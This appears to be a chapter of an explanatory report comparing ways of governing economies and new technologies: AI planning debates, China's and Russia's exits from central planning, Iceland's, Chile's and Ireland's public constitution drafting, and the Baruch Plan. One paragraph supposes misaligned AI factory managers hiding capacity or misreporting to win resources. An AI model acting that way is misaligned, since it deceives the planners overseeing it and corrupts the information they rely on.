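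A simulation published in June 2026 compared a computer planner with a market of 140 firms in the same artificial economy, but it assumed away most of what Hayek and his opponents were arguing about. The planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. After a simulated fuel shock, the planner left 8 per cent of essential demand unmet and the market 78 per cent. Fernández Salguero, who reports these results, warns against reading them as evidence for planning. The planner knew which industries supplied which others, while the firms did not use this information. About 41 per cent of industries in a typical run had no firm. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, and neither the planner nor the firms could invent anything.

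Critics of AI planning differ about which obstacle would remain. The AI company Thinking Machines, in a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2026), says that planning fails because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and privately held, and that a central AI system would face the same difficulty. A claim in the *Financial Times* held that an AI with everyone's transaction data would "bury Hayek". In a reply reproduced in Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026), the writer Saifedean Ammous follows Mises in arguing that the real problem is the lack of owners who bear profits and losses. Martinelli's *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (2024) argues that abolishing the market would remove entrepreneurs, whose initiative no planner could reproduce with AI.

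These objections are strongest while people still run the factories. A planner could use meters and payment records to see how much coal a steelworks burned without asking its manager, which would catch the false report in the earlier example. But those records would not show how much the factory could have produced with more effort. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, also expects people to manipulate whatever the planner measures, and warns that collecting enough data would require surveillance and concentrate political power. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*, even Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who proposed detailed computer planning in the 1990s, accepted that people need a reason to supply accurate information.

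Full automation would change the argument more than faster computers would. Soviet managers hid capacity to protect their bonuses and careers. An aligned AI manager would have neither, so the problems of motivation and truthful reporting might become much smaller. They would return if the AI systems were misaligned, or if rival owners trained them to win resources for their own factories. The planner would still have to guess which untried products and methods were worth developing. Several AI systems making different bets might discover more than a single planner, even if none needed profit as a motive.

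McAllester considers an economy in which people do no production or management, and asks whether it would be centrally planned or run by competing AI agents. He sets its goal as maximising output, weighted by what people pay for each good. This requires human buyers with money, so it depends on how a society without wages distributes income. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that markets serve people according to their ability to pay, and suggests that advanced AI might understand human needs, and how to meet them, better than present institutions do. A planner that tried to meet those needs would have to rank one person's against another's. In the Soviet Union the Politburo did this, and a perfect computer following its instructions would have produced more steel and weapons but still taken the peasants' grain.

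## Reform by trial in China and all at once in Russia

China and Russia both abandoned central planning, but in nearly opposite ways. From 1978 Chinese leaders let a few places try new rules before deciding whether to extend them to the whole country. Russia's first government after the Soviet collapse freed most prices on a single day in January 1992 and privatised most of its industry within about two and a half years. *How Reform Worked in China* (Qian, 2002) reports that China's total output went from less than half of Russia's in 1988 to more than double it ten years later. The two countries differed in much more than speed, so this comparison alone can't establish the common conclusion that reform should be gradual.

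### From one village to the whole countryside

Chinese farmers worked in collective teams and shared the harvest, so most of what a family produced by working harder went to other families. Late in 1978, eighteen households in Xiaogang, a poor village in Anhui province, secretly divided the collective's land among themselves. Each household would deliver its share of the grain the state required and keep the rest. This broke the rules, and the villagers had no protection if officials objected.

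The county's party secretary looked into the rumours in April 1979 but chose not to stop the farmers, according to The World of Chinese's *The Xiaogang Experiment*. In 1980 Wan Li, the head of the party in Anhui, praised them, and Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, said he saw no need to worry about the effect on the collective economy. *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth* reports that the share of production teams farming by household rose from 1.02 per cent at the end of 1979 to 98 per cent at the end of 1983. Some villages switched because their farmers wanted to, and others because officials now pressed them to do so.

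Lin (1989) reports in *The Household Responsibility System in China's Rural Reform* that agriculture grew by an average of 9.4 per cent a year between 1980 and 1985, the highest rate in the world. He considers household farming the most important cause. But the government also paid farmers much more for their crops, expanded free markets and let regions grow what suited them. Even this famous trial therefore did not follow Popper's rule of changing one thing at a time.

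### Special economic zones and village factories

In 1980 China's government opened four special economic zones on the south-east coast, including one in Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong. Foreign companies there paid lower taxes, and employers could hire workers on contracts instead of for life. If the zones had failed, the damage would have been small. Shanghai, which supplied a large share of the state's revenue, did not get a similar zone until 1990, in its Pudong district.

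The zones tested whole packages of policies, so nobody could say how much each policy contributed. They also account for less of China's growth than their fame suggests. Qian points out that foreign investment was tiny throughout the 1980s and, even at its peak, was only about a tenth of all investment. Inland provinces also grew quickly.

Much of the early industrial growth came from factories owned by townships and villages. Deng admitted in 1987 that the leadership had not anticipated their success. By 1993 these firms employed 52 million people. Qian thinks local government ownership worked because the law did not protect private owners, and officials had less reason to seize a factory whose profits paid for local roads and irrigation. In 1985 the firms reinvested 46 per cent of their after-tax profits and spent 49 per cent on local public services. Officials who might have blocked the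 growth of markets therefore benefited from it.

### Dual-track prices

Chinese planners had set the price of most industrial goods and a delivery quota for each factory. Under dual-track pricing, which became widespread in industry in the mid-1980s, factories still had to deliver their quotas at the plan price but could sell anything extra at whatever price buyers would pay. Qian and fellow economists Lawrence Lau and Gérard Roland showed why this need not leave anyone worse off.

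Suppose a mine must deliver 100 tonnes of coal to a power station at the plan price of 10 yuan a tonne. It could dig another 40 tonnes for 15 yuan a tonne, and a brickworks would pay up to 25 yuan a tonne for them. The mine would lose money selling the extra coal at the plan price, so it leaves that coal in the ground. Once the mine can sell the extra coal freely, it and the brickworks might agree on 20 yuan a tonne. Each would gain 5 yuan a tonne, or 200 yuan on the 40 tonnes, and the power station would still get its 100 tonnes at 10 yuan.

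If the government frees the whole price instead, the power station has to pay 20 yuan for the coal it used to buy at 10. Assuming it still needs all 100 tonnes, the changes from the original plan are as follows.

| Reform | Mine | Power station | Brickworks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-track prices | +200 | 0 | +200 | +400 |
| One free price | +1,200 | −1,000 | +200 | +400 |

Both reforms create 400 yuan of new value, because both bring the extra coal to the brickworks. But freeing the price also moves 1,000 yuan from the power station to the mine, which gives the power station a reason to oppose that reform.

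The example depends on the mine continuing to deliver its quota. If the mine could secretly divert 30 of the 100 tonnes to the market, it would earn another 300 yuan and the power station would run short. Dual-track pricing therefore requires a state that can still enforce the old plan, as China's could. State grain purchases rose only slightly between 1978 and 1988, from 47.8 million to 50.5 million tonnes, while the harvest grew from 304.8 million to 394.1 million. Planned coal deliveries rose from 329 million to 427 million tonnes between 1981 and 1989, while coal sold outside the plan more than doubled, from 293 million to 628 million.

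Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, objects that the two prices made some people rich without doing useful work. In the example, anyone with the connections to get 1,000 tonnes at the plan price could resell them for a profit of 10,000 yuan. He traces much of China's present wealth inequality to such deals. The theory allows this because it compares each person's position only with their position before the reform. But inflation of almost 19 per cent in 1988 and anger at profiteering by officials helped bring protesters onto the streets in 1989.

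People may also change their behaviour before the reform begins. A mine that expects free prices next year has a reason to hold back coal this year. *Dual Track Liberalization* finds that when people expect the reform, dual-track reform keeps its advantages only if the old rules controlled quantities as well as prices, as they generally did in planned economies.

Most of the double prices for industrial goods disappeared in the early 1990s, but some lasted much longer. In October 2021, Caixin's *China Should Waste No Time in Ending Dual-Track Power Pricing* was still urging the government to end them for electricity.

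### How the centre controlled local trials

*Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann, 2008) describes how local officials in China try out measures and the central leadership decides which to keep. A local official with an unapproved idea needs a senior patron to protect it. If the results suit the leadership's priorities, ministries set up official test sites, pick some as models and spread the policy "from point to surface". The Communist Party had used a similar method for land reform in the 1940s, when it lacked the staff to carry out the policy everywhere at once.

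China's leaders could carry out reforms without agreeing on an end goal. In *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009), Heilmann explains that they never settled what form state industry should finally take, since most of them found sweeping privatisation undesirable or unacceptable. Coordinated reforms of state firms, welfare and the bureaucracy stalled in the mid-1980s. Later trials also often failed, but they taught officials the drawbacks of each option. The leadership used that experience to push through large changes quickly when the Soviet Union collapsed and again during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98.

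This process worked best where officials could profit from it. *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* finds that trials helped private and foreign businesses expand but largely failed to improve public services, which needed active supervision by citizens and strict enforcement by the central government. Some reforms also had obvious losers. State firms laid off more than 25 million workers around 2000, so dual-track pricing had postponed some of the hardship of leaving the planned economy without preventing it.

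### What 633 trials taught the government

Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, tested how well the government learned from policy trials. They collected 19,812 official documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 trials run by 98 central ministries and commissions. About 46 per cent of the trials never led to a national policy, and the government usually abandoned these quietly by not extending them.

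But the trials took place in favourable conditions. In 80.7 per cent of them, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out, although the government's guidelines call for representative sites. Ambitious local politicians were keener to take part, and ministers favoured places where they had connections. The government also tended to avoid places with recent unrest.

Suppose, for example, that a policy raises growth by 2 percentage points in rich counties and lowers it by 1 point in poor ones, and a third of counties are rich. If the policy were applied everywhere, its average effect would be zero. But if four-fifths of the test sites were rich, the trial would show a misleading average gain of 1.4 points (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1).

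Something like this happened when the government let provinces deal directly with counties on budgets, bypassing the cities in between. The first counties to try it were unusually rich, and they benefited. Poorer counties that joined later did worse than before. Wang and Yang estimate that the policy would have had no net effect nationwide. The government kept the trial going long enough to reach poorer counties and never made the policy national.

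Local officials also tried harder during trials, spending about 5 per cent more on the relevant area of policy. Wang and Yang found no such increase elsewhere when a policy went national. The government did not fully allow for this extra effort, or even for luck. If a test county's income from land doubled for unrelated reasons, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to spread to the whole country. The effect is modest, but there would be none if the government had read its trials correctly. The resulting national policies worked better in places that resembled the test sites, so poorer regions gained less from them.

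### Why Russian reformers chose speed

Boris Yeltsin's government inherited an economy in which people had plenty of roubles but the shops were nearly empty, because by late 1991 the Soviet state was printing money to cover its deficit while holding prices down. Regions were also keeping their food for themselves. Yegor Gaidar, the economist in charge of the reforms, feared hunger in the cities that winter and believed that only higher prices would persuade farms and factories to sell.

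Gradual reform also looked discredited, because managers had used the limited freedom they got under Gorbachev to divert goods from planned deliveries to better-paying customers. The planning ministries were collapsing, so nobody could have enforced the planned deliveries that a dual-track system requires.

The reformers' other reasons for acting all at once were political. They expected to be popular only briefly and wanted to act before the old ministries and the Communists could regroup. They also wanted to create millions of property owners who would resist a return to planning. In November 1991 the Russian parliament let Yeltsin make economic reforms by decree for a year. He told Russians that life would get worse for about six months and that prices would then fall.

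On 2 January 1992 the Russian government freed roughly 90 per cent of consumer prices, keeping controls on energy and some basic foods. Goods returned to the shops within weeks. But prices rose about 3.5-fold in January and 26-fold over the year, so savings in roubles lost about 96 per cent of their purchasing power. Prices rose more than ninefold again in 1993, partly because the central bank kept creating money to lend to failing enterprises. Annual inflation did not fall to about 22 per cent until 1996.

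### Vouchers and the oligarchs

In October 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in a state enterprise, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Russia had privatized more than 14,000 medium-sized and large enterprises by mid-1994.

To win over managers and workers who could have obstructed the sale, the government let them buy a controlling 51 per cent of their own firm cheaply. Most firms took this option, and insiders ended up with about two-thirds of the shares in a typical privatised company. Managers usually controlled the workers' votes, and outside investors, who might have replaced a bad manager, had little say. Few people could judge what a share was worth, and many sold their vouchers for a few dollars in cash or goods.

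The largest fortunes came from a later scheme. In 1995 the government, which was short of money and faced an election, borrowed from a few banks and pledged shares in big oil and metals companies as security. When it didn't repay, the banks auctioned the shares, mostly to their own allies. A bank led by Mikhail Khodorkovsky gained control of the oil company Yukos for about $300 million, and within two years the company was worth several billion dollars on the stock market. The government made this corrupt bargain three years after freeing prices, and a slower price reform might not have prevented it.

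By then Yeltsin had also settled his dispute with parliament by force. A majority of voters backed his economic policy in a referendum in April 1993, but parliament had turned against it. In September he dissolved parliament, which the constitution did not allow, and in October army tanks shelled the parliament building. In December voters approved a new constitution that made the president very powerful.

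### Falling output and early deaths

Russia's measured output fell by about 40 per cent between 1991 and 1998 and did not return to its 1991 level until about 2006. The loss of welfare was probably smaller, because some of the lost output was weapons and shoddy goods that nobody would have bought freely, and because statisticians no longer recorded some activity.

Male life expectancy in Russia fell from about 64 years in 1990 to less than 58 in 1994. In 2009 the sociologist David Stuckler and two colleagues linked mass privatisation in former communist countries to a rise in deaths of about 13 per cent among working-age men. Other researchers found that the link disappeared when they analysed the data differently. Alcohol probably killed many of the men who died, and some of them might have died earlier without Gorbachev's campaign against drinking in the late 1980s. The reforms may have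 added stress and unemployment, but nobody has established how many deaths they caused.

### Whether gradual reform is better

Poland's experience is evidence against blaming Russia's troubles on speed. On 1 January 1990 the Polish government freed most prices, cut subsidies and made the currency convertible. It also kept monetary policy much tighter than Russia later did. Output fell by roughly 15 to 18 per cent over two years, and unemployment reached about 16 per cent. But growth returned in 1992, and by 1996 Poland was producing more than it had before the reform. It sold its large state firms slowly, and its main mass-privatisation programme began only in 1995. Because a country can free prices quickly and privatise slowly, "fast" and "gradual" are poor labels for whole reforms.

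Other countries don't fit the simple conclusion either. Ukraine freed its economy more slowly than Russia, and its output fell by about 60 per cent. Belarus kept most of its controls and suffered a smaller fall, helped by cheap Russian energy. Vietnam freed most of its prices in 1989 without a collapse in output.

Like China, Vietnam was mostly a country of farmers. More than 70 per cent of Chinese workers were in agriculture when the reforms began, and fewer than a fifth worked for the state. A farmer who moved to a village factory produced more almost immediately, and no state factory had to close to free him for the job. Most Russians already had industrial or office jobs in the state sector, so new businesses could grow only if much of that sector shrank. Poland had other advantages, including private farms and creditor governments that cancelled half the debt it owed them.

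Qian attributes much of the difference between China and Russia to temporary arrangements, such as dual-track prices, that gave powerful people a reason to support reform, and not only to starting conditions. Neither country had secure property rights or reliable courts in the 1990s. His argument is convincing for China, but the arrangements would have been hard to use in Moscow in 1992. The most important of them needed a central plan that still worked, so a Soviet government might have been able to try them ten years earlier.

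China's leaders also never experimented with their own hold on power. Villagers could elect their village committees from the late 1980s, under party supervision. When Buyun, a township in Sichuan province, held a direct election for its chief official in 1998, the authorities declared it unconstitutional and did not extend the practice. In 1989 the leadership had sent the army against protesters in Beijing, killing at least hundreds of people. Because the party had a monopoly on force, reformers had years in which no election could remove them, but people harmed by a policy could neither vote the leadership out nor safely publicise the harm.

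The trials depend on officials' willingness to take risks. Wang and Yang count 76 new trials in 2013 but about half as many in 2020, and attribute part of the decline to ministries taking more direct control of their local offices. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (2023) cites scholars who believe discouraging local trials under Xi Jinping could threaten the regime's survival, because the trials help it adapt.

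### How many years the trials took

The average trial in Wang and Yang's data lasted 2.25 years before it stopped spreading or became national policy. The important reforms took longer.

| Reform | Period of trial | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Household farming | 1978 to near-universal use in 1983 | 5 |
| Dual-track industrial prices | 1985 to mostly single prices by 1993 | 8 |
| Carbon emissions trading | 2011 to national policy in 2021 | 10 |
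| Opening to foreign business | First zones in 1980 to general opening in 1992 | 12 |
| County budget reform | 2002 to abandonment in 2015 | 13 |
| State enterprises | 1978 to large-scale restructuring in 1997–98 | About 20 |

China had this time partly because its early reforms succeeded. Heilmann notes that rapid growth in private and foreign business reduced the pressure to fix state industry immediately, and Russia had no such growth in 1992.

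If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could, an average Chinese trial would span as much technological change as now happens in 22 years. Officials could shorten some trials by collecting and analysing results much faster than Chinese ministries did in the 1980s, but a trial of a new farming rule would still have to last until the harvest.

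## Constitutions drafted with the public in Iceland and Chile

After crises, Iceland and Chile invited the public to help write new constitutions, whereas China's leaders tested reforms on people who had no vote on the results. Icelanders sent proposals to the drafters online, and Chileans elected a convention made up mostly of people from outside the main parties. Elkins and colleagues associate wide participation with longer-lasting constitutions, but neither country's draft came into force.

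Taking part in drafting a constitution, by suggesting, debating or writing the text, is different from having the power to make it law. In Iceland that power belonged to two successive parliaments, and in Chile to the voters.

### Iceland's forum and council

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008. Crowds banging pots and pans outside parliament helped bring down the government, and a centre-left coalition took over in 2009. Iceland has no army, and nobody tried to settle its constitutional disputes by force.

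In November 2010 about 950 people in Iceland, most of them chosen at random, spent a day discussing what a new constitution should protect. A committee of seven experts summarised their views for the drafters. Later that month voters elected 25 drafters from 522 candidates, on a turnout of about 36 per cent. Ministers and members of parliament could not stand. The Supreme Court annulled the election because of procedural flaws, although these did not affect the outcome, according to the University of Iceland's *The Constitutional Council (2011)*. Parliament then appointed the winners to a Constitutional Council, except for one who declined and was replaced.

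The Council started work in April 2011 and soon decided to write a new constitution instead of revising the 1944 one, according to nordics.info's *Iceland’s Constitutional Revision and the “New Constitution”*. Its members streamed their full meetings, published a new draft every week and discussed it with the public on social media. They approved the final text unanimously on 29 July. It would have given votes equal weight across the country, made natural resources national property and let voters demand referendums. Most later amendments would have needed one vote in parliament and a referendum.

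### How much public comments changed the draft

Icelanders posted 311 substantive proposals on the Council's website. Hudson (2017), in *Does Public Participation Really Matter?*, compared successive drafts and found 29 changes that followed a specific request, so about 9 per cent of the proposals apparently changed the text. On 21 June, for example, one person cited a United Nations report that described internet access as a human right. Three days later the Council added a right to internet access. Someone else asked for uncensored access, and the draft of 12 July made it "unrestricted".

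Proposals about rights were roughly 16 percentage points more likely to succeed than proposals about political institutions. Drafters can add a right without rewriting much else, but a new electoral system takes power from someone and affects many other articles. Proposals from organised groups did no better than those from individuals.

Hudson's method shows that a request came before a change, which doesn't prove that it caused the change. For example, council members could have read the United Nations report themselves. But none of the members he showed his list to thought any of the connections were false. Parties and lobbyists had also mostly stayed away, so the drafters had few other outside influences.

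Only 204 people, fewer than one in 1,000 registered voters, wrote all the proposals, and they were not typical Icelanders. About three-quarters were men, and nine men wrote almost a quarter of the proposals. In *When public participation matters*, the political scientist Hélène Landemore compared the Council's text with drafts by experts. She found the Council's version slightly more liberal on religious rights and credited the open process. However, the Council's members also differed from the experts in other ways, which could explain the result even if the public had no influence.

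Public proposals have usually had less influence elsewhere. Hudson's doctoral thesis, *The impact of public participation in constitution making*, found negligible effects in South Africa, where parties were strong, and scattered effects in Brazil, where they were weak. He attributes the difference to party strength. The number of proposals may also have limited their influence. South Africa's drafters received about 15,000 and Brazil's about 73,000, too many to discuss one by one without something like AI-assisted deliberation.

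Egypt's experience in 2012 supports Hudson's emphasis on politics. Maboudi and Nadi analysed more than 650,000 online votes and comments and found that the drafters were more likely to change unpopular articles. This tendency weakened sharply after non-Islamists boycotted the drafting assembly.

It is less clear whether participation leads to better government. Hudson cites one study linking participation to more democracy afterwards, especially when people take part early, and another linking it to less democracy in countries emerging from conflict or authoritarian rule. He also argues that consultation can increase support for a constitution even if the drafters ignore every proposal, because few participants can tell whether their input had any effect.

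### Why Iceland's parliament did not adopt the text

Some council members expected parliament to pass their draft, while others expected it to make heavy amendments. But the government took no position on the draft's contents for more than a year. Opposition parties used a filibuster to stop a referendum from being held alongside the June 2012 presidential election, when turnout would probably have been higher.

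The referendum took place on 20 October, and Statistics Iceland (2013) put turnout at 48.9 per cent. Voters answered six questions. According to the National Electoral Commission's *Outcome of the counting of votes cast in the referendum* (2012), 64.2 per cent wanted the Council's proposals to form the basis of a new constitution and 31.7 per cent did not. The rest gave no valid answer. On another question, 74.0 per cent wanted natural resources that were not privately owned to become national property.

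The referendum was advisory, but some supporters said parliament now had a democratic duty to pass the draft with its substance unchanged. The Icelandic legal scholar Björg Thorarensen disagrees. She thinks citizens can help prepare a constitution, but elected representatives must remain free to decide whether to adopt it. The existing constitution required two parliaments to approve any amendment, with an election in between. She adds that the draft needed more work, since many Icelandic scholars and the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, had criticised it. Parliament had left only about four months for this work.

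Thorvaldur Gylfason, a member of the Council, accuses parliament of betrayal in Verfassungsblog's *Putsch* (2013). He points out that 32 of its 63 members had publicly declared support for the bill, yet the speaker never put it to a vote. But the next parliament would also have had to pass the bill, and the two main opposition parties won 38 of the 63 seats in April 2013, so passing it earlier might only have postponed its defeat.

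Hudson suggests that drafting the text openly may have made it harder to enact. Keeping the parties out gave the public more influence, but it also left no party with much reason to fight for the result.

Before the 2013 election, parliament introduced a temporary alternative to the old amendment procedure. An amendment could pass with the support of two-thirds of parliament and at least 40 per cent of the whole electorate in a referendum. With a two-to-one majority like that of 2012, this would require a turnout of about 60 per cent. The 80 per cent turnout that Gylfason says is required would be needed only if the vote were almost tied. Supporters in 2012 made up 31 per cent of the electorate, which would have been too few.

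Later governments also failed to pass smaller revisions, although 58 per cent of people in a 2017 poll still supported the Council's draft. *Between the Two Pillars* (Somauroo, 2026) treats the 1944 constitution as still in force.

### Chile's elected convention

Protests began in Santiago in October 2019 after a small rise in underground fares. They grew into a revolt against the economic system and the 1980 constitution of General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. *Chile's Constitutional Reform Process Rebooted* (2022), from the German research institute GIGA, explains that later governments had removed most of the constitution's authoritarian rules, but large social reforms still needed special majorities.

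President Sebastián Piñera sent soldiers onto the streets, and about 30 people died in the unrest. After a month, most parties agreed to let the public decide whether to replace the constitution. The parties had little authority left to decide this alone, since only 2 to 6 per cent of people trusted them in surveys cited by Hitotsubashi University. The agreement kept the army, the police and ordinary government under the existing authorities while the convention did its work.

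Chileans then voted five times in just over three years.

| Date | Vote | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Whether to write a new constitution | About 51% (voluntary) | 78.3% in favour |
| May 2021 | Election of the convention | About 43% (voluntary) | Right-wing coalition won 37 of 155 seats |
| September 2022 | The convention's text | About 86% (compulsory) | 61.9% against |
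| May 2023 | Election of a new council | About 85% (compulsory) | Right-wing parties won 34 of 51 seats |
| December 2023 | The council's text | 84.5% (compulsory) | 55.8% against |

Chile's convention had almost equal numbers of men and women and 17 seats for indigenous peoples. Independents could run together on lists, and they won 103 seats. Each article needed a two-thirds majority. Right-wing politicians had pressed for this rule because they expected to win at least a third of the seats, which would have forced both sides to compromise. They fell well short of the 52 votes needed to block an article, so left-wing parties and independents could write the text without them.

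After a year the convention produced a text of 388 articles. It would have made Chile a plurinational state, which recognises indigenous peoples as nations within it. It would also have added social rights, protected abortion and replaced the Senate with a weaker chamber for the regions. Later parliaments could have amended it by a four-sevenths vote in both chambers, though some major changes would also have needed a referendum.

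### Why Chileans rejected the first text

Voters approve about 96 per cent of new constitutions put to a referendum, according to *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda* by Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez. Chile's rejection was therefore very unusual.

Compulsory voting is one possible explanation. The think tank LyD (2022) counted over 5.4 million more voters than in 2020, and many of them may never have wanted a new constitution. But votes for change also fell, from about 5.9 million to 4.9 million, so new voters can't be the whole explanation. In a Datavoz (2022) survey before the referendum, 28 per cent of those who planned to reject the text said they had voted for a new constitution in 2020. That figure is uncertain, because about 66 per cent of all respondents claimed to have voted in 2020, when turnout was about 51 per cent.

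Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez tested whether voters also disliked the content of the text. They asked people to choose between imaginary constitutions in four pairs. To measure how much each feature changed people's choices, they randomly varied whether the state was plurinational, how the legislature was organised, who paid for pensions, and how to weigh nature against property rights. People did not clearly penalise any of the convention's proposals, and they preferred its pension plan to the existing system. Those who planned to reject the real text were mostly indifferent to the proposals, although they favoured keeping a single national state.

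The two researchers think that judgements about the government mattered more. Gabriel Boric, the left-wing president who took office in March 2022, had backed the text and was losing popularity. In their statistical models, a one-unit rise in support for his government went with a 56 per cent increase in the probability of approving the text, while a shift of one standard deviation to the left went with an increase of only 5 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a one-unit rise can mean going from opposing the government to supporting it, and one standard deviation is a much smaller step. People who liked the text may also have supported Boric for the same reasons.

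Other surveys suggest that the text's contents mattered more. In one, opponents most often named plurinationalism as a crucial reason for their vote. However, people may repeat reasons they heard during a campaign, and it was easier to persuade voters against the text than for it. Good Authority describes an experiment with 1,204 Chileans in August 2022, in which calling the text extreme and divisive increased opposition, but calling it reasonable and consensual did not increase support. The convention had also damaged its own reputation, for example when one prominent member admitted that he had lied about having leukaemia.

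Chileans could have rejected the text for most of these reasons without preferring the old constitution. GIGA reports that most of those who rejected the text still wanted a new constitution.

### The second draft

In December 2022 the parties agreed on a more tightly controlled process. They fixed 12 principles in advance, and Congress appointed 24 experts to write a first draft, which an elected council could change by a three-fifths majority. The hard-right Republican Party had opposed replacing the constitution at all, but it won 23 of the council's 51 seats. The traditional right won another 11, which gave the two groups three votes more than they needed, so once again one side could write the text without the other.

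Critics said the resulting draft threatened women's rights and the secular state, according to International IDEA's *Chileans reject draft constitution in second referendum* (2023). When Ipsos (2023) asked opponents for their reasons, 24 per cent said the text removed or endangered existing rights, 19 per cent distrusted the council and 17 per cent disagreed with particular articles.

This second defeat helps test the explanations for the first. Boric was still unpopular in December 2023, and his opponents had written the draft. If Chileans had rejected the 2022 text only because they disliked his government, the new one should have done well. Its defeat makes more sense if both texts were too one-sided for voters in the middle, or if many Chileans distrusted anything politicians offered them. The Ipsos answers suggest that both reasons mattered, but that the contents of the texts mattered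 somewhat more than distrust.

Boric said there would be no third attempt during his term, so the 1980 constitution remained in force. It had become easier to amend, though, because in August 2022 Congress had lowered the required majority from two-thirds to four-sevenths, or from 104 votes to 89 in the 155-seat lower chamber.

### Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on abortion

Ireland asked a group of citizens about one provision of its constitution. Since 1983 the constitution had given a pregnant woman and her fetus an equal right to life, which ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. In 2016 parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people, chaired by a judge. They spent five weekends on the question and heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women affected by the law. In April 2017, 87 per cent of those voting said Ireland should not keep the provision in full.

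Like Iceland's Council, the Assembly could not enact its own proposals. But a committee of both houses of parliament examined its recommendations and proposed repeal, with abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The parties therefore had to deal with the issue before the public voted, and the government published an outline of the law that would follow. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 per cent voted for repeal on a turnout of 64.1 per cent. The result was binding, and parliament passed the new abortion law that December.

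Irish voters also had an easier choice because they faced a single question, while Chileans who liked most of the 388 articles but strongly objected to a few could only accept or reject them all. However, Irish opinion had been moving towards reform before the Assembly met, so repeal might have succeeded without it.

Voters can also reject amendments developed this way. Another Citizens' Assembly and another parliamentary committee in Ireland recommended changing what the constitution says about the family and about women's role in the home. The government put its own wording to voters in March 2024, and 67.7 per cent voted against the family amendment and 73.9 per cent against the other.

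## International control of new technologies: the Baruch Plan and Intelsat

Iceland's parliament and Chile's voters could each decide whether a new constitution took effect, and the decision bound everyone in the country. Nobody can bind sovereign states this way, so an international institution needs the consent of every state that could wreck it. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, which owned a worldwide system of communications satellites, and governments kept it going for 37 years.

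### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

In September 1944 two American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up with the American bomb project within four years, and that too much secrecy might start an arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how such warnings helped make international control official American policy. The forecast was off by only about a year. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officials.

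In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan to control atomic energy internationally. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In less than eight weeks they finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

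The consultants rejected a simple ban on atomic weapons, even one with inspections. The same materials and plants can serve power stations and bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what each government intended. The consultants proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. If any government then opened its own uranium mine, that would be a violation whatever the mine's purpose. The Authority would also do research so that it knew enough to recognise a secret weapons programme.

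The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed. But a country could seize one of these plants. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, thought this might cut the time it needed to build a bomb from several years to 12 months. The consultants also expected to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but such fuel turned out to be impossible to make.

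The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages. It could keep making bombs after the Authority opened, and the report left the date for stopping to be decided later.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to negotiate, and Baruch presented his version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also expected to revise the boundary between dangerous and safe activities as the science changed.

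Baruch's main addition was a call for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which he made in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in such cases, because a violator might build a bomb before the Council had finished debating.

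According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants deliberately said nothing about enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Most UN members were closer to the United States, and the veto protected the Soviet Union against them. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto had little practical value here, since the only real penalty for a great power would have been war, which countries could threaten without the Security Council's permission.

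### Which side would go first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons outright. Governments would destroy their existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws. They would consider how to check compliance only afterwards, and the Security Council veto would still apply.

The two plans put the same steps in opposite order, and each country would have been badly exposed if the other's plan had broken down halfway. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would by then have revealed its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process without losing much. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether Soviet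 scientists were building their own. American troops were also leaving Europe, and U.S. officials relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army there.

Smaller steps might have reduced the risk. In December 1945 the State Department suggested that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. But no sequence could make the risks equal, because if the agreement broke down, the Americans could have rebuilt their bombs, while the Soviet Union could not have made its uranium sites secret again.

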